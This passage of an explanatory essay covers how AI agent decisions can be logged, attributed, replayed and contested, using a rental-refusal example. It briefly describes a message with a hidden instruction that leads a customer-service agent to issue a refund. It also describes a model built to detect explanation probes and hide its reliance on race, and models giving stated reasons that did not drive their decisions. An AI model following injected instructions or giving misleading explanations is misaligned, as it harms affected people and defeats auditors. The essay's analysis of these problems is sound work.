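Sharif's format requires every entry to record whether the agent wrote it before, during or after the action. The first version, from March 2026, lacked this field. Sharif added it in August because a log written afterwards could satisfy the format without showing that any check had stopped anything. If a policy blocks the agent or the agent passes a decision to a human, the entry must now come first. For systems that count as high-risk under the AI Act, an entry must also precede any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

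These rules might not cover the applicant's rejection. "Denied" in Sharif's format means that a policy blocked the agent's action, but here the agent decided to reject her and sent the letter without being blocked. Since the AI Act's high-risk list does not include selecting private tenants, the landlord's agent could write its entry afterwards and still comply.

An agent could also label a late entry as an early one. Sharif forbids this, but the label alone can't prevent it. B separates two claims that people easily confuse. Two records "correspond" if they agree about what happened, whereas "precedence" means the decision came before its effect. If the landlord's record and the applicant's email both show a refusal for 50 points, they correspond, but the landlord might have written the record after the email.

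To prove that the record came before the action, B suggests making the action depend on something that did not exist before the decision. In the rental case, the record system could generate a random code as it saves the decision, and the mail system could refuse to send any rejection without one. If the same code appears in the record and the email, the record came first. Each code must expire and work only once, or an old decision could be used to authorise any number of later emails. Independent timestamps on the record and the email are another option. If an organisation has neither codes nor timestamps, B would require it to label the record "correspondence-only". Proving that the record came first does not show that the stated reason was the real one.

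### Detecting later edits

The landlord might also rewrite the record after the complaint. A common protection is a hash chain. SHA-256 is a function that turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a one-letter change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a chain, each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

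h_i = SHA-256(r_i ‖ h_{i−1})

Here r_i is the text of entry i, h_{i−1} is the hash of the previous entry, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The hashes in this example are invented and cut to four characters:

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit agency: score 55, two missed payments | 7c1e | 7c1e |
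| 2 | 50 points, below 60: refuse | b09a | e52b |
| 3 | Refusal sent | 41d7 | 9f30 |

After the complaint, someone changes entry 2 to "Employment history too short: refuse". An auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets e52b, but the log still has b09a. If the editor replaces b09a as well, entry 3's recorded hash no longer matches, because it was computed using b09a.

Someone with full control of the log could change an entry, recompute every later hash and leave a consistent chain. The auditor would catch this only with a copy of the old final hash, 41d7, that the landlord could not alter. FINOS therefore calls for records that an outsider can verify without privileged access to the operator's systems, and suggests storing hashes in a log that people can add to but not delete from. In Sharif's format, each entry stores the hash of the previous one, so no hash in the chain covers the last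 entry. A digital signature on that entry would protect it from changes by anyone who does not hold the key.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. Entry 1 wrongly attributes two missed payments to the applicant, and the chain will preserve that mistake. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the agent never logged, since the next entry links to the last one logged.

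A protected record can still lack useful information. For a decision, Sharif requires only a category such as "reject". The optional fields include a confidence score, the number of alternatives the agent considered, a reference to the policy and a hash of its reasoning. The rental record could therefore read "reject, two alternatives, scoring rule 4", followed by a 64-character hash that nobody can turn back into a reason. The landlord would have to store the reasoning separately and could then use the hash to show that the text had not changed.

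### Refusals and things that did not happen

Agents also affect people by doing nothing. For example, the landlord's agent might put the application on hold until an employer's reference arrives. If the reference never comes and the flat goes to someone else, the log will contain no refusal because the agent never sent one.

B argues that this gap comes from recording actions rather than decisions. A decision exists whether or not an action follows, so a system that records decisions can also show permissions it refused, permissions that expired and unkept promises. To cover waiting, B adds a rule that the system should make an entry whenever a case enters a state that someone may later need to ask about. An entry such as "On hold since 3 March, waiting for the employer" would give the applicant something to challenge, though B concedes that it would not show that anyone was chasing the reference.

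According to B, few systems keep records of what they refused and almost none sign them, although people need those records most often. B gives no figures for this, but the argument is persuasive at least for blocked actions. If a permission check stopped the landlord's agent from overwriting a stranger's credit file, the record of that refusal might be the only warning that the agent had tried. Sharif's format has standard codes for such cases, including one for an agent that lacked the necessary permission. These codes are useful to an engineer but would mean little to an applicant.

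If an agent can bypass a check, a recorded refusal doesn't prove that the refused action never happened. Some systems only advise, and the agent can go ahead anyway. B recommends that each record show whether the system that produced it can block an action or only advise against it.

### Which unasked choices deserve an entry

An agent makes many choices that nobody asked it to make, and recording them all would make the important ones hard to find. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and reports the residents' price. The teacher checks the figure against the website and finds it correct, but has to pay a surcharge at the door because the agent's assumption was wrong.

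An experiment at the University of Washington tested whether people draw different conclusions when they can see the analyses an agent could have chosen but did not. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. For each of two research questions, they estimated the answer, looked at results labelled as AI-generated, and then estimated again. One question was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and the other was how the size of a fight affects a capuchin monkey's chance of winning. Expert analysts had specified many defensible ways to analyse each dataset, and the experiment used nine per question, with results that ranged from positive to negative. For one question, each participant saw only the highest or lowest of the nine results. For the other, they saw either three results or all nine, together with the analysis choices behind them.

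The main measure was how far people moved towards an extreme result:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

The weight participants gave a result ranges from 0, if they ignored it, to 1, if they adopted it completely. Seeing alternatives lowered the weight on extreme results by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41), a standardised effect of −0.63, which is very large for psychological research. Participants also spent about 138 seconds longer on the results and found the task more demanding. Only six named a specific alternative when asked what they would try next.

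The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use than in the experiment, because participants in the single-result condition always saw one of the two most extreme results. An agent that returned a typical result would mislead people less. The sample came largely from one university, and the researchers departed from their registered plan by removing outlying scores. They compared three alternatives with nine, but the estimates were too uncertain to show which number is better.

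Pu and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, looked at an agent's choices while it was still working. They built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the user's instructions left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore and lets the user ask questions. Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with the panel and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web tools.

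The panel showed 54 decisions and 58 suggestions, and participants opened 45 of these 112 items. While the agent was still working, six participants found decisions they did not want. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of rose from 4 to 6. But the median for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Because the panel combined three features, the study cannot isolate the effect of the list of decisions. Participants also worked on assigned tasks in a single session, and five said their interest came partly from novelty.

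The panel showed one participant, a designer without a coding background, real gaps in an algorithm. She had deliberately left such things to the agent and wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. A choice can be important without interesting the person reading about it, so a record needs some way to sort choices by reader.

Both studies tested people using an agent for their own purposes, not people in the applicant's position. But they suggest that a landlord's employee reviewing the refusal is unlikely to think of alternatives the record omits. A sensible test for recording a choice is whether a reasonable alternative could have changed the outcome. If the agent rounded her income to the nearest €10, her score could change by at most 0.1 points, so the rounding doesn't need an entry. If she also earned €500 a month from a second job and the agent left it out, the omission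 lowered her score by 10 points and lost her the flat. The assumption that both missed payments were hers had the same effect.

If a formula produces the score, the agent can run this test automatically by recalculating the score under each alternative. The test takes more computation when a language model judges the whole application, because the model has to run again for each alternative. Some choices are worth recording even if they don't change the outcome, especially those that are hard to undo or that affect someone outside the case, such as an edit to another person's file.

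### Replaying a decision

A good record also lets someone run the decision again, either to check it or to see whether one fewer missed payment would have changed the outcome. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the engineering side of the AI Act, recommends logging each run of a model and giving each dataset and run its own identifier, so that people can trace which inputs led to unwanted behaviour.

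The replay has to use the saved inputs. Suppose the agency removes the namesake's payment in May and the landlord reruns the March application against the live file. The applicant now gets 60 points, and the agent wrongly appears to have made an arithmetic mistake. Sharif's format would not prevent this, because it stores hashes of the inputs, which can be used to check a saved copy but not to recover the inputs.

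Replay is harder if a language model made the judgement. Such models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same application can be refused on one run and accepted on the next. Saving the settings and the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence) helps, but small differences in how the provider's computers perform the calculation can still change the result. An investigator may need to run the case a hundred times and count the refusals. With 95 refusals, the original decision was typical of the system, but with 50 it was close to a coin toss, and the applicant would surely want to know that.

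Providers also withdraw old models. After that, nobody outside the provider can rerun the decision on the model that made it, and rerunning it on a newer model mainly shows how the newer model behaves. The landlord can partly make up for this by saving every model output and every tool response. Investigators can then use these saved records to replay the remaining steps without contacting the credit agency again or sending the applicant a second refusal.

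### How long to keep records

The AI Act requires much less than a full decision record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as live face recognition, including the time of each use and the people who verified a match. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

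Article 12 of the AI Act requires events to be recorded but doesn't mention reasons or protection against tampering. A company could therefore comply with the Act's logging rules and still be unable to tell people why its agent refused them. FINOS states that its Tier 1 falls short of Article 12 for Annex III systems, which seems too strict, since a good event log could arguably meet a duty to record events. Sharif wrongly states that the article requires logs to follow recognised standards.

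Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, which may exclude those on a provider's platform. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* notes that providers have their own six-month minimum. A dispute can last much longer than that. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. An organisation that deletes its records after six months may no longer have what it needs to explain a decision when a court orders it to.

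Keeping everything for years can conflict with data protection law. The rental record contains the applicant's income and payment history, and the agent's reasoning text may repeat both. The GDPR requires controllers to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have data erased in some circumstances. Erasing an entry breaks an ordinary hash chain, because the auditor can no longer recompute that entry's hash.

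Sharif proposes keeping raw personal data out of the chain and storing only hashes there. If an entry must be deleted, a "tombstone" replaces its content and keeps the chain intact. A hash made before the deletion can still confirm the original text if someone produces a copy, but if no copy survives, the reason can't be recovered. Hashes also protect simple facts poorly. If the hashed text is only a monthly income, anyone can hash every whole number up to 10,000 and see which one matches.

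A workable compromise is to keep the readable record in a separate store with restricted access and a deletion date, and to put only its hash in the chain. The landlord could delete the agent's lengthy working text early and keep the inputs, assumptions and stated reason for as long as the applicant can bring a challenge. The GDPR can permit this retention because the right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation needs for legal claims.

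The namesake, who never applied for the flat, also has privacy rights. A complete copy of the record would reveal the namesake's missed payment to the applicant. The landlord cannot remove the entry first, because nobody else knows that the payment is not the applicant's until she sees the entry and disputes it.

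## Finding which factors decided the outcome

A complete record lists everything the agent used, but the applicant needs to know which factors led to her losing the flat. Investigators usually work this out by changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes. This requires no access to the system's internals, so the same methods work on the landlord's formula and on a language model. The two main methods are feature attribution, which estimates how much each input counted for or against the applicant, and counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change to the inputs that would reverse the decision.

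### Dividing the blame among the inputs

Feature attribution explains the applicant's 50 points by comparing them with another score. Suppose the landlord compares her with a typical accepted applicant, who earns three times the rent, has a credit score of 70 and has missed no payments. That person gets 88 points, which leaves a gap of 38 to explain.

The best-known way to divide the gap comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a group's winnings among its members. In the rental case, it starts with the typical accepted applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, and notes how far the total moves with each swap. The effect of a swap can depend on the swaps before it, so the rule averages over every possible order:

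φ_j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over every group S of inputs that leaves out j

Here φ_j is input j's share of the gap, n is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the result when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs have the typical values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The shares always add up to the whole gap.

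The landlord's formula only adds up weighted inputs, so the order makes no difference and the rule becomes much simpler:

φ_j = w_j(x_j − x̄_j)

The share is the input's weight, w_j, times the difference between the applicant's value, x_j, and the typical value, x̄_j.

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Typical accepted applicant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ÷ rent | 20 | 2.4 | 3 | −12 |
| Credit score | 0.4 | 55 | 70 | −6 |
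| Missed payments | −10 | 2 | 0 | −20 |
| Total points | | 50 | 88 | −38 |

The missed payments account for just over half of the gap. The full calculation needs eight totals for three inputs, but more than a billion for thirty. SHAP, the best-known software for calculating these shares, therefore usually estimates them from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

These shares depend on whom the landlord picks for the comparison, known as the baseline. Here are two alternatives:

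| Baseline | Income | Credit score | Missed payments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical accepted applicant (88 points) | −12 | −6 | −20 | −38 |
| Average of everyone who applied: income 2.2 times the rent, score 50, one missed payment (54 points) | +4 | +2 | −10 | −4 |
| Accepted applicants with high incomes: income 4 times the rent, score 70, one missed payment (98 points) | −32 | −6 | −10 | −48 |

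The arithmetic is correct in every row, but her income counts in her favour in the second and is the main reason for the refusal in the third. A landlord who would rather not discuss the credit file could choose the third row without lying. The applicant can't interpret an attribution unless she knows its baseline.

The result also depends on what the landlord uses the method to explain. Suppose it explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the points. Starting again from the typical accepted applicant, the landlord can swap in the real applicant's three values in six different orders. In three of those orders, the total falls below 60 when her missed payments are swapped in, and in the other three, when her income is. Income and missed payments now get half the blame each, and the credit score gets none.

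This is even harder when a language model reads the whole application, because nobody can say what the "typical" version of a sentence in a covering letter would be. Deleting the sentence instead may leave a letter unlike any the model normally receives.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

Counterfactual explanations avoid the baseline and ask what would have had to be different. The standard method comes from a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who treated the question as a search:

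min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the altered version's score, and y′ is the target score of 60 points. The squared term penalises missing the target, and d(x, x′) penalises differing from the real application. As λ rises, the search puts more weight on the target, until it finds a version that scores 60 and still resembles the original.

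Three single changes would get the applicant to exactly 60:

- an income of €2,900 instead of €2,400
- a credit score of 80 instead of 55
- one missed payment instead of two

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the search compares euros with missed payments. A common solution is to divide each change by the amount that input typically varies between applicants. Suppose that amount is €600 for income, 10 points for credit scores and 1 for missed payments. The changes then measure 0.83, 2.5 and 1, so the search returns the change in income. If incomes typically vary by only €400, the income change measures 1.25 and the search returns the missed payment instead. This scaling can therefore affect whether the applicant hears about her payment record, and people outside the company are unlikely to think to ask about it.

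There are also endless combinations, such as an income of €2,700 with a credit score of 65. The decision-maker can pick whichever true counterfactual suits it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) doubt that any general procedure would pick the one a person needs to challenge the decision. This matters in practice because the CJEU has suggested that a counterfactual could be a sufficient explanation in credit profiling.

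Much of the research on counterfactuals is about recourse, which means helping someone get a different result next time. Recourse assumes that the decision was right and that the person should change. Even if that is so, a counterfactual can be poor advice. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger. The rental applicant would need a 21% pay rise to earn €2,900, and she cannot undo a payment she missed last year.

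Inputs also affect one another, which a simple search ignores. Removing a missed payment from the applicant's file would probably raise her credit score as well, so her correct total may be above 60. The most practical advice might concern something the search never varied, such as the rent. With her present income and the same file, she would have passed for a flat at €827 a month, but the search can find that only if it is set up to vary the rent.

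To contest a decision, a person needs different counterfactuals, often about things she cannot change. Huang and Grote give the example "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview." A company would also have to check combinations, because a model might accept a white man but reject both a white woman and a black man. Even with only one alternative for each, ten such characteristics produce 1,023 combinations to test.

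Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit is necessary because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. In the rental case, if the system returned points, an applicant could work out every weight in the formula from their own result and the answers to three well-chosen questions. A landlord with such a simple rule might as well publish it. If engineers have written a rule in formal logic, a solver could derive the conditions that would reverse the decision.

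### When the file is wrong

Neither method checks whether the inputs are true. Attribution shows that the applicant lost 10 points for the payment she missed and 10 for her namesake's, but it doesn't show that the second isn't hers. A counterfactual might expose the error, but only if it happens to mention the missed payments. If the landlord writes "You would have got the flat with an income of €2,900", she has no reason to look at her credit file. If he writes "with one missed payment instead of two", she may notice that she only ever missed one.

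Huang and Grote make the same point with the example of a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. She would spot the error if the bank told her which debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, but it might give her a different explanation. They recommend asking her to confirm the record, which takes less work and catches every error she can recognise. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) calls the general problem "explanation without evidence". For example, someone might learn that her credit history is insufficient but have no way to check it.

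In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that popular explanation methods cannot establish that a decision was wrong, even when the file is accurate. People usually find a decision suspicious because the explanation clashes with common sense, for instance with the idea that two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer. They prove that such a clash shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the person's case, so its decision about that person may still be right.

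In one of their counterexamples, each borrower has a number between 0 and 1 that equals the true probability that the borrower will repay. The lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses a woman at 0.2, and she learns that it would have approved her at just over 0.25. She is right that such a small difference should not matter, but her refusal was correct, and the mistake is that the model approves people at just over 0.25.

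The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It deals with counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, each paired with one common-sense rule. LIME imitates the model near a single case with a simple weighted sum, and Anchors looks for conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. The theorems don't cover Shapley values, although Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to extend to other methods. They illustrate the clashes with models trained on data about 1,000 German borrowers. The model behind the LIME and counterfactual examples was right 68% of the time, in a dataset where approving everybody would be right 70% of the time. The examples therefore show that clashes can happen, but not how often a competent model would produce them.

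A bigger limitation is that the argument assumes people have only general intuitions to judge an explanation by. The rental applicant also knows her own history. If she is told that one fewer missed payment would have got her the flat, and her bank statements prove that she missed only one, she has shown that the refusal was wrong by the landlord's own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this. They list incorrect inputs among three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision, and they want people to be able to rerun the model with corrected values, which is a counterfactual test. Their argument works well against explanations that the company selects and people can judge only by common sense, but it is much weaker against counterfactuals that people can choose themselves and check against their own records.

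Another kind of evidence on the list is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender could have used any of ten such models, and seven would refuse a borrower while three would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten are wrong about her, and the lender may have no good reason to trust the one it happened to install. The remaining kind is a relevant fact the model did not use, such as a glowing reference from her last landlord.

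Huang and Grote also set a lower standard, which requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, not to reverse the decision. A model error on a case close to hers might meet that standard, though Freiesleben and colleagues consider such an error a very weak signal because most models make mistakes on some cases.

### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Explanation methods can contradict one another about the same decision. *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, a guide to explaining credit models, traces the concern to work published from 2018 onwards. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that tiny changes to an input could change the explanation, and Krishna and colleagues later documented outright disagreements between methods.

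The rental case contains such a disagreement. When the landlord attributed the yes-or-no decision to its factors, none of it was attributed to the applicant's credit score, yet a credit score of 80 would have been enough to reverse the refusal. Both results are correct, because the attribution only raised her score to the typical 70, which would have brought her total to 56, while the counterfactual search could try higher scores. A company that runs several methods will therefore often have several defensible explanations to choose from.

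More recent results are mixed. On an ordinary classification task, Chaduvula and colleagues obtained stable rankings of the inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order every time. This is reassuring, but a method can consistently misrepresent how a model reached its decision. Stability may also vary between groups of people, and *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) proposes a way to test for this. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out that theoretical guarantees for methods that explain single decisions exist only for simple models. The landlord's formula is a very simple model, whereas a language model is among the most complex.

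When explanations of the same decision disagree, a dishonest company can choose the one that suits it. Bordt, Raidl and colleagues (2022) argue that most people who ask for an explanation have interests opposed to those of the organisation that provides it. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can find, but a bank that expects a discrimination claim may want the least revealing one. The researchers conclude that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable for achieving the law's objectives.

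In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that explanations from LIME and SHAP can be manipulated. Both methods test a model on artificial cases made by altering a real one. The researchers built a model that based its decisions about real people on race, but could usually detect the artificial cases and based those decisions on something irrelevant. The explanations then tended to identify the irrelevant feature as the reason. A regulator could detect this by comparing the model's decisions about real people, provided the company had kept records of them.

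The landlord's choice of baseline is harder to catch because it involves no false statement. Comparing the applicant with high earners raises the points attributed to her income from 12 to 32 and halves those attributed to her missed payments. The best protection is probably to make companies commit to the baseline, and the distance used for counterfactuals, before they know whose case they will explain.

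### Why one step does not explain a run

The methods so far explain a single calculation, but an agent may take dozens of steps before that calculation. Suppose the credit agency's agent took thirty steps to assemble the applicant's report. At step 9 it searched for payment records by name, without her date of birth. At step 30 it sent the landlord's agent a report with two missed payments.

Feature attribution at step 30 would show that the report depended on two entries in the agent's notes. That is faithful to step 30 but doesn't explain how the second entry got into the notes. Running the method on all thirty steps would produce thirty lists of how much each input contributed, with no obvious way to combine them. The method also measures only inputs that the agent used, so none of the lists would give any weight to the missing date of birth.

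Chaduvula and colleagues met this problem when they applied attribution to agents. Across many runs, attribution could identify the kinds of behaviour that tended to accompany success, but it could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. For that, they had to examine the run's log. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) reports a related finding about agents that search for documents. The experiment removed one document from a list of ten search results and let the agent continue without it. A document's apparent usefulness on its own did not predict how much it mattered to the run.

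The step that decided an outcome may come before the most visible one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Someone reading the log might blame the step that issued the refund, but the agent had already decided by then.

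### Rerunning from a chosen step

To find out whether a step mattered, investigators can restore the situation just before it, change one thing and let the agent carry on. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the basic calculation for an event e_i in a run τ:

ΔU(e_i) = U(τ) − U(τ[e_i → ∅])

An event's effect is the outcome's score, U, minus the score after a rerun without the event. Acceptance scores 1 and refusal scores 0. If the applicant was refused but gets the flat in a rerun without the namesake's payment, the effect is 0 − 1 = −1, so that entry caused the refusal.

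Because a language model's output varies, one rerun proves little, and measuring a factor's effect takes repeated reruns both with and without the change. Suppose the credit agency reruns its agent 20 times from step 9 with the date of birth added to the search, and 18 of the reports would get the applicant accepted. If 15 of 20 reruns of the original search would also get her accepted, the correction added only 15 percentage points to her chance of acceptance, and the original run was mostly bad luck. If only 2 of those 20 would, the correction added 80 points.

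Shah points out that rerunning an agent from an early step can also make that step look responsible for a later mistake. Suppose the agent only opened a blank report at step 3. Rerunning from step 3 also repeats the search at step 9, and this time the agent may happen to include the date of birth. Step 3 then appears to have affected the outcome. To avoid this error, Shah looks for the last step from which a rerun still changes the result by more than chance would explain. If the agent often recovers when rerun from step 9 but hardly ever from step 10, the mistake became fixed at step 9.

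Another way to reduce the effect of chance is to reuse the random numbers from the original run, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes. Any difference in the outcome should then come from the change. This requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of a commercial provider often lack.

Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. Perhaps the landlord's agent could have asked the applicant about the payments, and her answer would have prevented the refusal. Correcting either agent's mistake would then have been enough, so testing the mistakes one at a time gives each the full blame. Shapley's rule can divide the blame between steps just as it does between inputs, and here it would give each mistake half. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step process in which two steps shared the blame. The method gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45,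 close to the correct total of 0.91, and gave the third almost nothing. Shah has validated the approach only on artificial cases, where the right answer is known in advance. Even if both mistakes contributed equally to the refusal, the two organisations may not be equally at fault.

### How well reruns work

In 2025, researchers mostly asked language models to read the log of a failed run and name the decisive step. The best accuracy on the Who&When benchmark was about 14%. Those models are now out of date, and the scoring also has problems, because such benchmarks compare the answer with a label that may reflect a habit of the people or models that wrote it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs, better than every trained method tested. Many of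 these failures were omissions, and the labels usually marked the step where the agent gave up, whereas a language model judge tended to choose an earlier cause.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. It took 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock in an average of 66 steps. Each of 13 recent models read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The simulation returned to that exact point five times, each time making the replacement and letting the original agent continue. As a control, it also repeated the agent's original action five times from the same point. A model's score was the success rate with its replacement minus the control's success rate.

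When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded anyway, which made this control essential. Compared with it, the models raised the success rate by 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. For five of the 62 runs, no model found a repair that worked. A model did 17.1 points worse when it had to choose the last step than when it could choose freely, so this shortcut, which works on labelled benchmarks, fails here.

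The models often disagreed about where a run had gone wrong. Two models picked the same step 62% of the time, and one model that examined every run twice picked the same step both times in only 74% of runs. Picking the most common step was also no guarantee of being right. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth for actual repairs.

In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a proper email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Three models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order, which worked one to three times out of five. Another model increased a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, although it succeeded in three out of five when it repeated its original refund. The refund diagnosis would have made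 a plausible explanation, and only the rerun showed that it was wrong.

Changes at two different steps could make the same run succeed, just as three different changes could reverse the rental refusal. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can succeed without identifying the earliest cause. An organisation could therefore choose to report the step that someone else was responsible for.

Reruns can reveal what the agent failed to do. In 17 of the 62 runs, the agent never opened an attachment it needed. These runs were easier to repair than those where it had looked at the images and still failed, because the correction was often just to make the agent look at the attachment. For an affected person, "the agent never opened your payslip" could be the most useful explanation.

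The results come from small agents, a simulated shop and failures that Canale and Soulis selected because they recurred, so success rates elsewhere may differ. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) report a comparable rate for maths, programming, web search and medical questions, with changes to a step repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%). However, they re-executed only the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the change would have worked. They also did not control for runs that would have succeeded on a second attempt without the change.

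### From failed tasks to refused applicants

Most of this research examines runs that the operator considers failures. The rental refusal was a success by that measure, since the landlord's agent completed its task. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill this gap with more than 1,300 annotated runs that include ordinary completed actions and refusals of unsafe requests. Rerunning can work for any outcome someone can specify, so the landlord could ask which step led to "refused" instead of "failed". But the landlord would have no automatic way to check that acceptance was the right answer.

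Rerunning a 30-step run 20 times from each step takes 9,300 steps in total, which is manageable for one complaint but not for every decision. An investigator can avoid most of those steps by testing only the assumptions and rejected alternatives in the decision record.

Changing a step also requires information that the record doesn't contain. Saved tool responses are enough to repeat the original run, but if the agent now searches by name and date of birth, they won't include the results. The investigator needs a copy of the credit agency's database as it stood in March, or a realistic simulation of it. Running the changed steps on the live system could alter real records. The landlord could test his own agent with one fewer missed payment, but only the credit agency could rerun the search that put the namesake's payment in her file.

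## How far an agent's own account of its reasons can be trusted

Asking an agent why it refused an application takes seconds and produces an answer in plain language, whereas rerunning the agent takes time, money and access to the systems it used. An organisation may therefore be tempted to pass the agent's answer straight to the applicant.

Suppose the landlord drops the formula and lets the agent judge each application freely. The agent refuses the applicant and writes, "Your income is too low for this rent." Without a calculation to check, the landlord cannot tell from that sentence whether income affected the decision.

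### How a model comes to state a reason

A language model writes in small pieces, each roughly a word long. For each piece, it runs a large calculation over all the text so far, which gives a probability for every possible next piece. This process produces both the refusal and every word of the reason given for it.

A self-explanation, the reasons a model gives for its own decision, can come before or after the decision. If the model writes a chain of thought first, that text becomes part of its input when it decides, so the reasoning can affect the outcome. But it may not, because something in the file, such as the applicant's surname, may already have biased the model towards refusal, and the model may then write reasoning that supports refusal.

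A reason that a model writes after making a decision cannot have affected that decision. When a model explains why it refused a rental application, it reads the application and its own refusal and continues with words that are likely to follow them. Landlords often turn people down over income, so "income too low" is a likely continuation whatever produced this refusal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such text "self-narration". For example, a model that writes "I am uncertain" may only be repeating what people write in similar situations.

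Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. This claim is probably too strong. A model can reuse intermediate results from its earlier calculations when it writes later words, so some trace of how it reached a decision may still be available when it explains that decision. But the explanation may not use that trace.

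People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

### Testing a stated reason

The usual test is to insert something into the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the insertion. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked whether Jordan did so to be helpful or to take credit, a model picks "to be helpful". If adding the word "secretly" makes the model switch to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

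The landlord can test "income too low" in the same way. Because the agent's answers vary, each version of the application needs several runs. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 19 |
| Income €2,900 instead of €2,400 | 18 |
| Income €4,000 | 17 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 4 |

At €2,900 the agent still refuses her almost every time, so another €500 a month would not have got her the flat. The landlord also tries €4,000, because the agent might require four times the rent. Varying only her income isn't enough, because her income and her missed payments might each be sufficient for a refusal. Correcting either one would then change nothing, and "income too low" would still be a true reason. The last row rules this out. With one missed payment the agent usually accepts her on €2,400, so her income was not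 what kept her out. The letter cited her income, which hardly affected the decision, and omitted her missed payments, which led to the refusal.

To score a model over many such tests, Cheah and colleagues record two things for each insertion. Influence, I, is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it didn't. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted text and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between them:

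Faithfulness = Corr(I, M)

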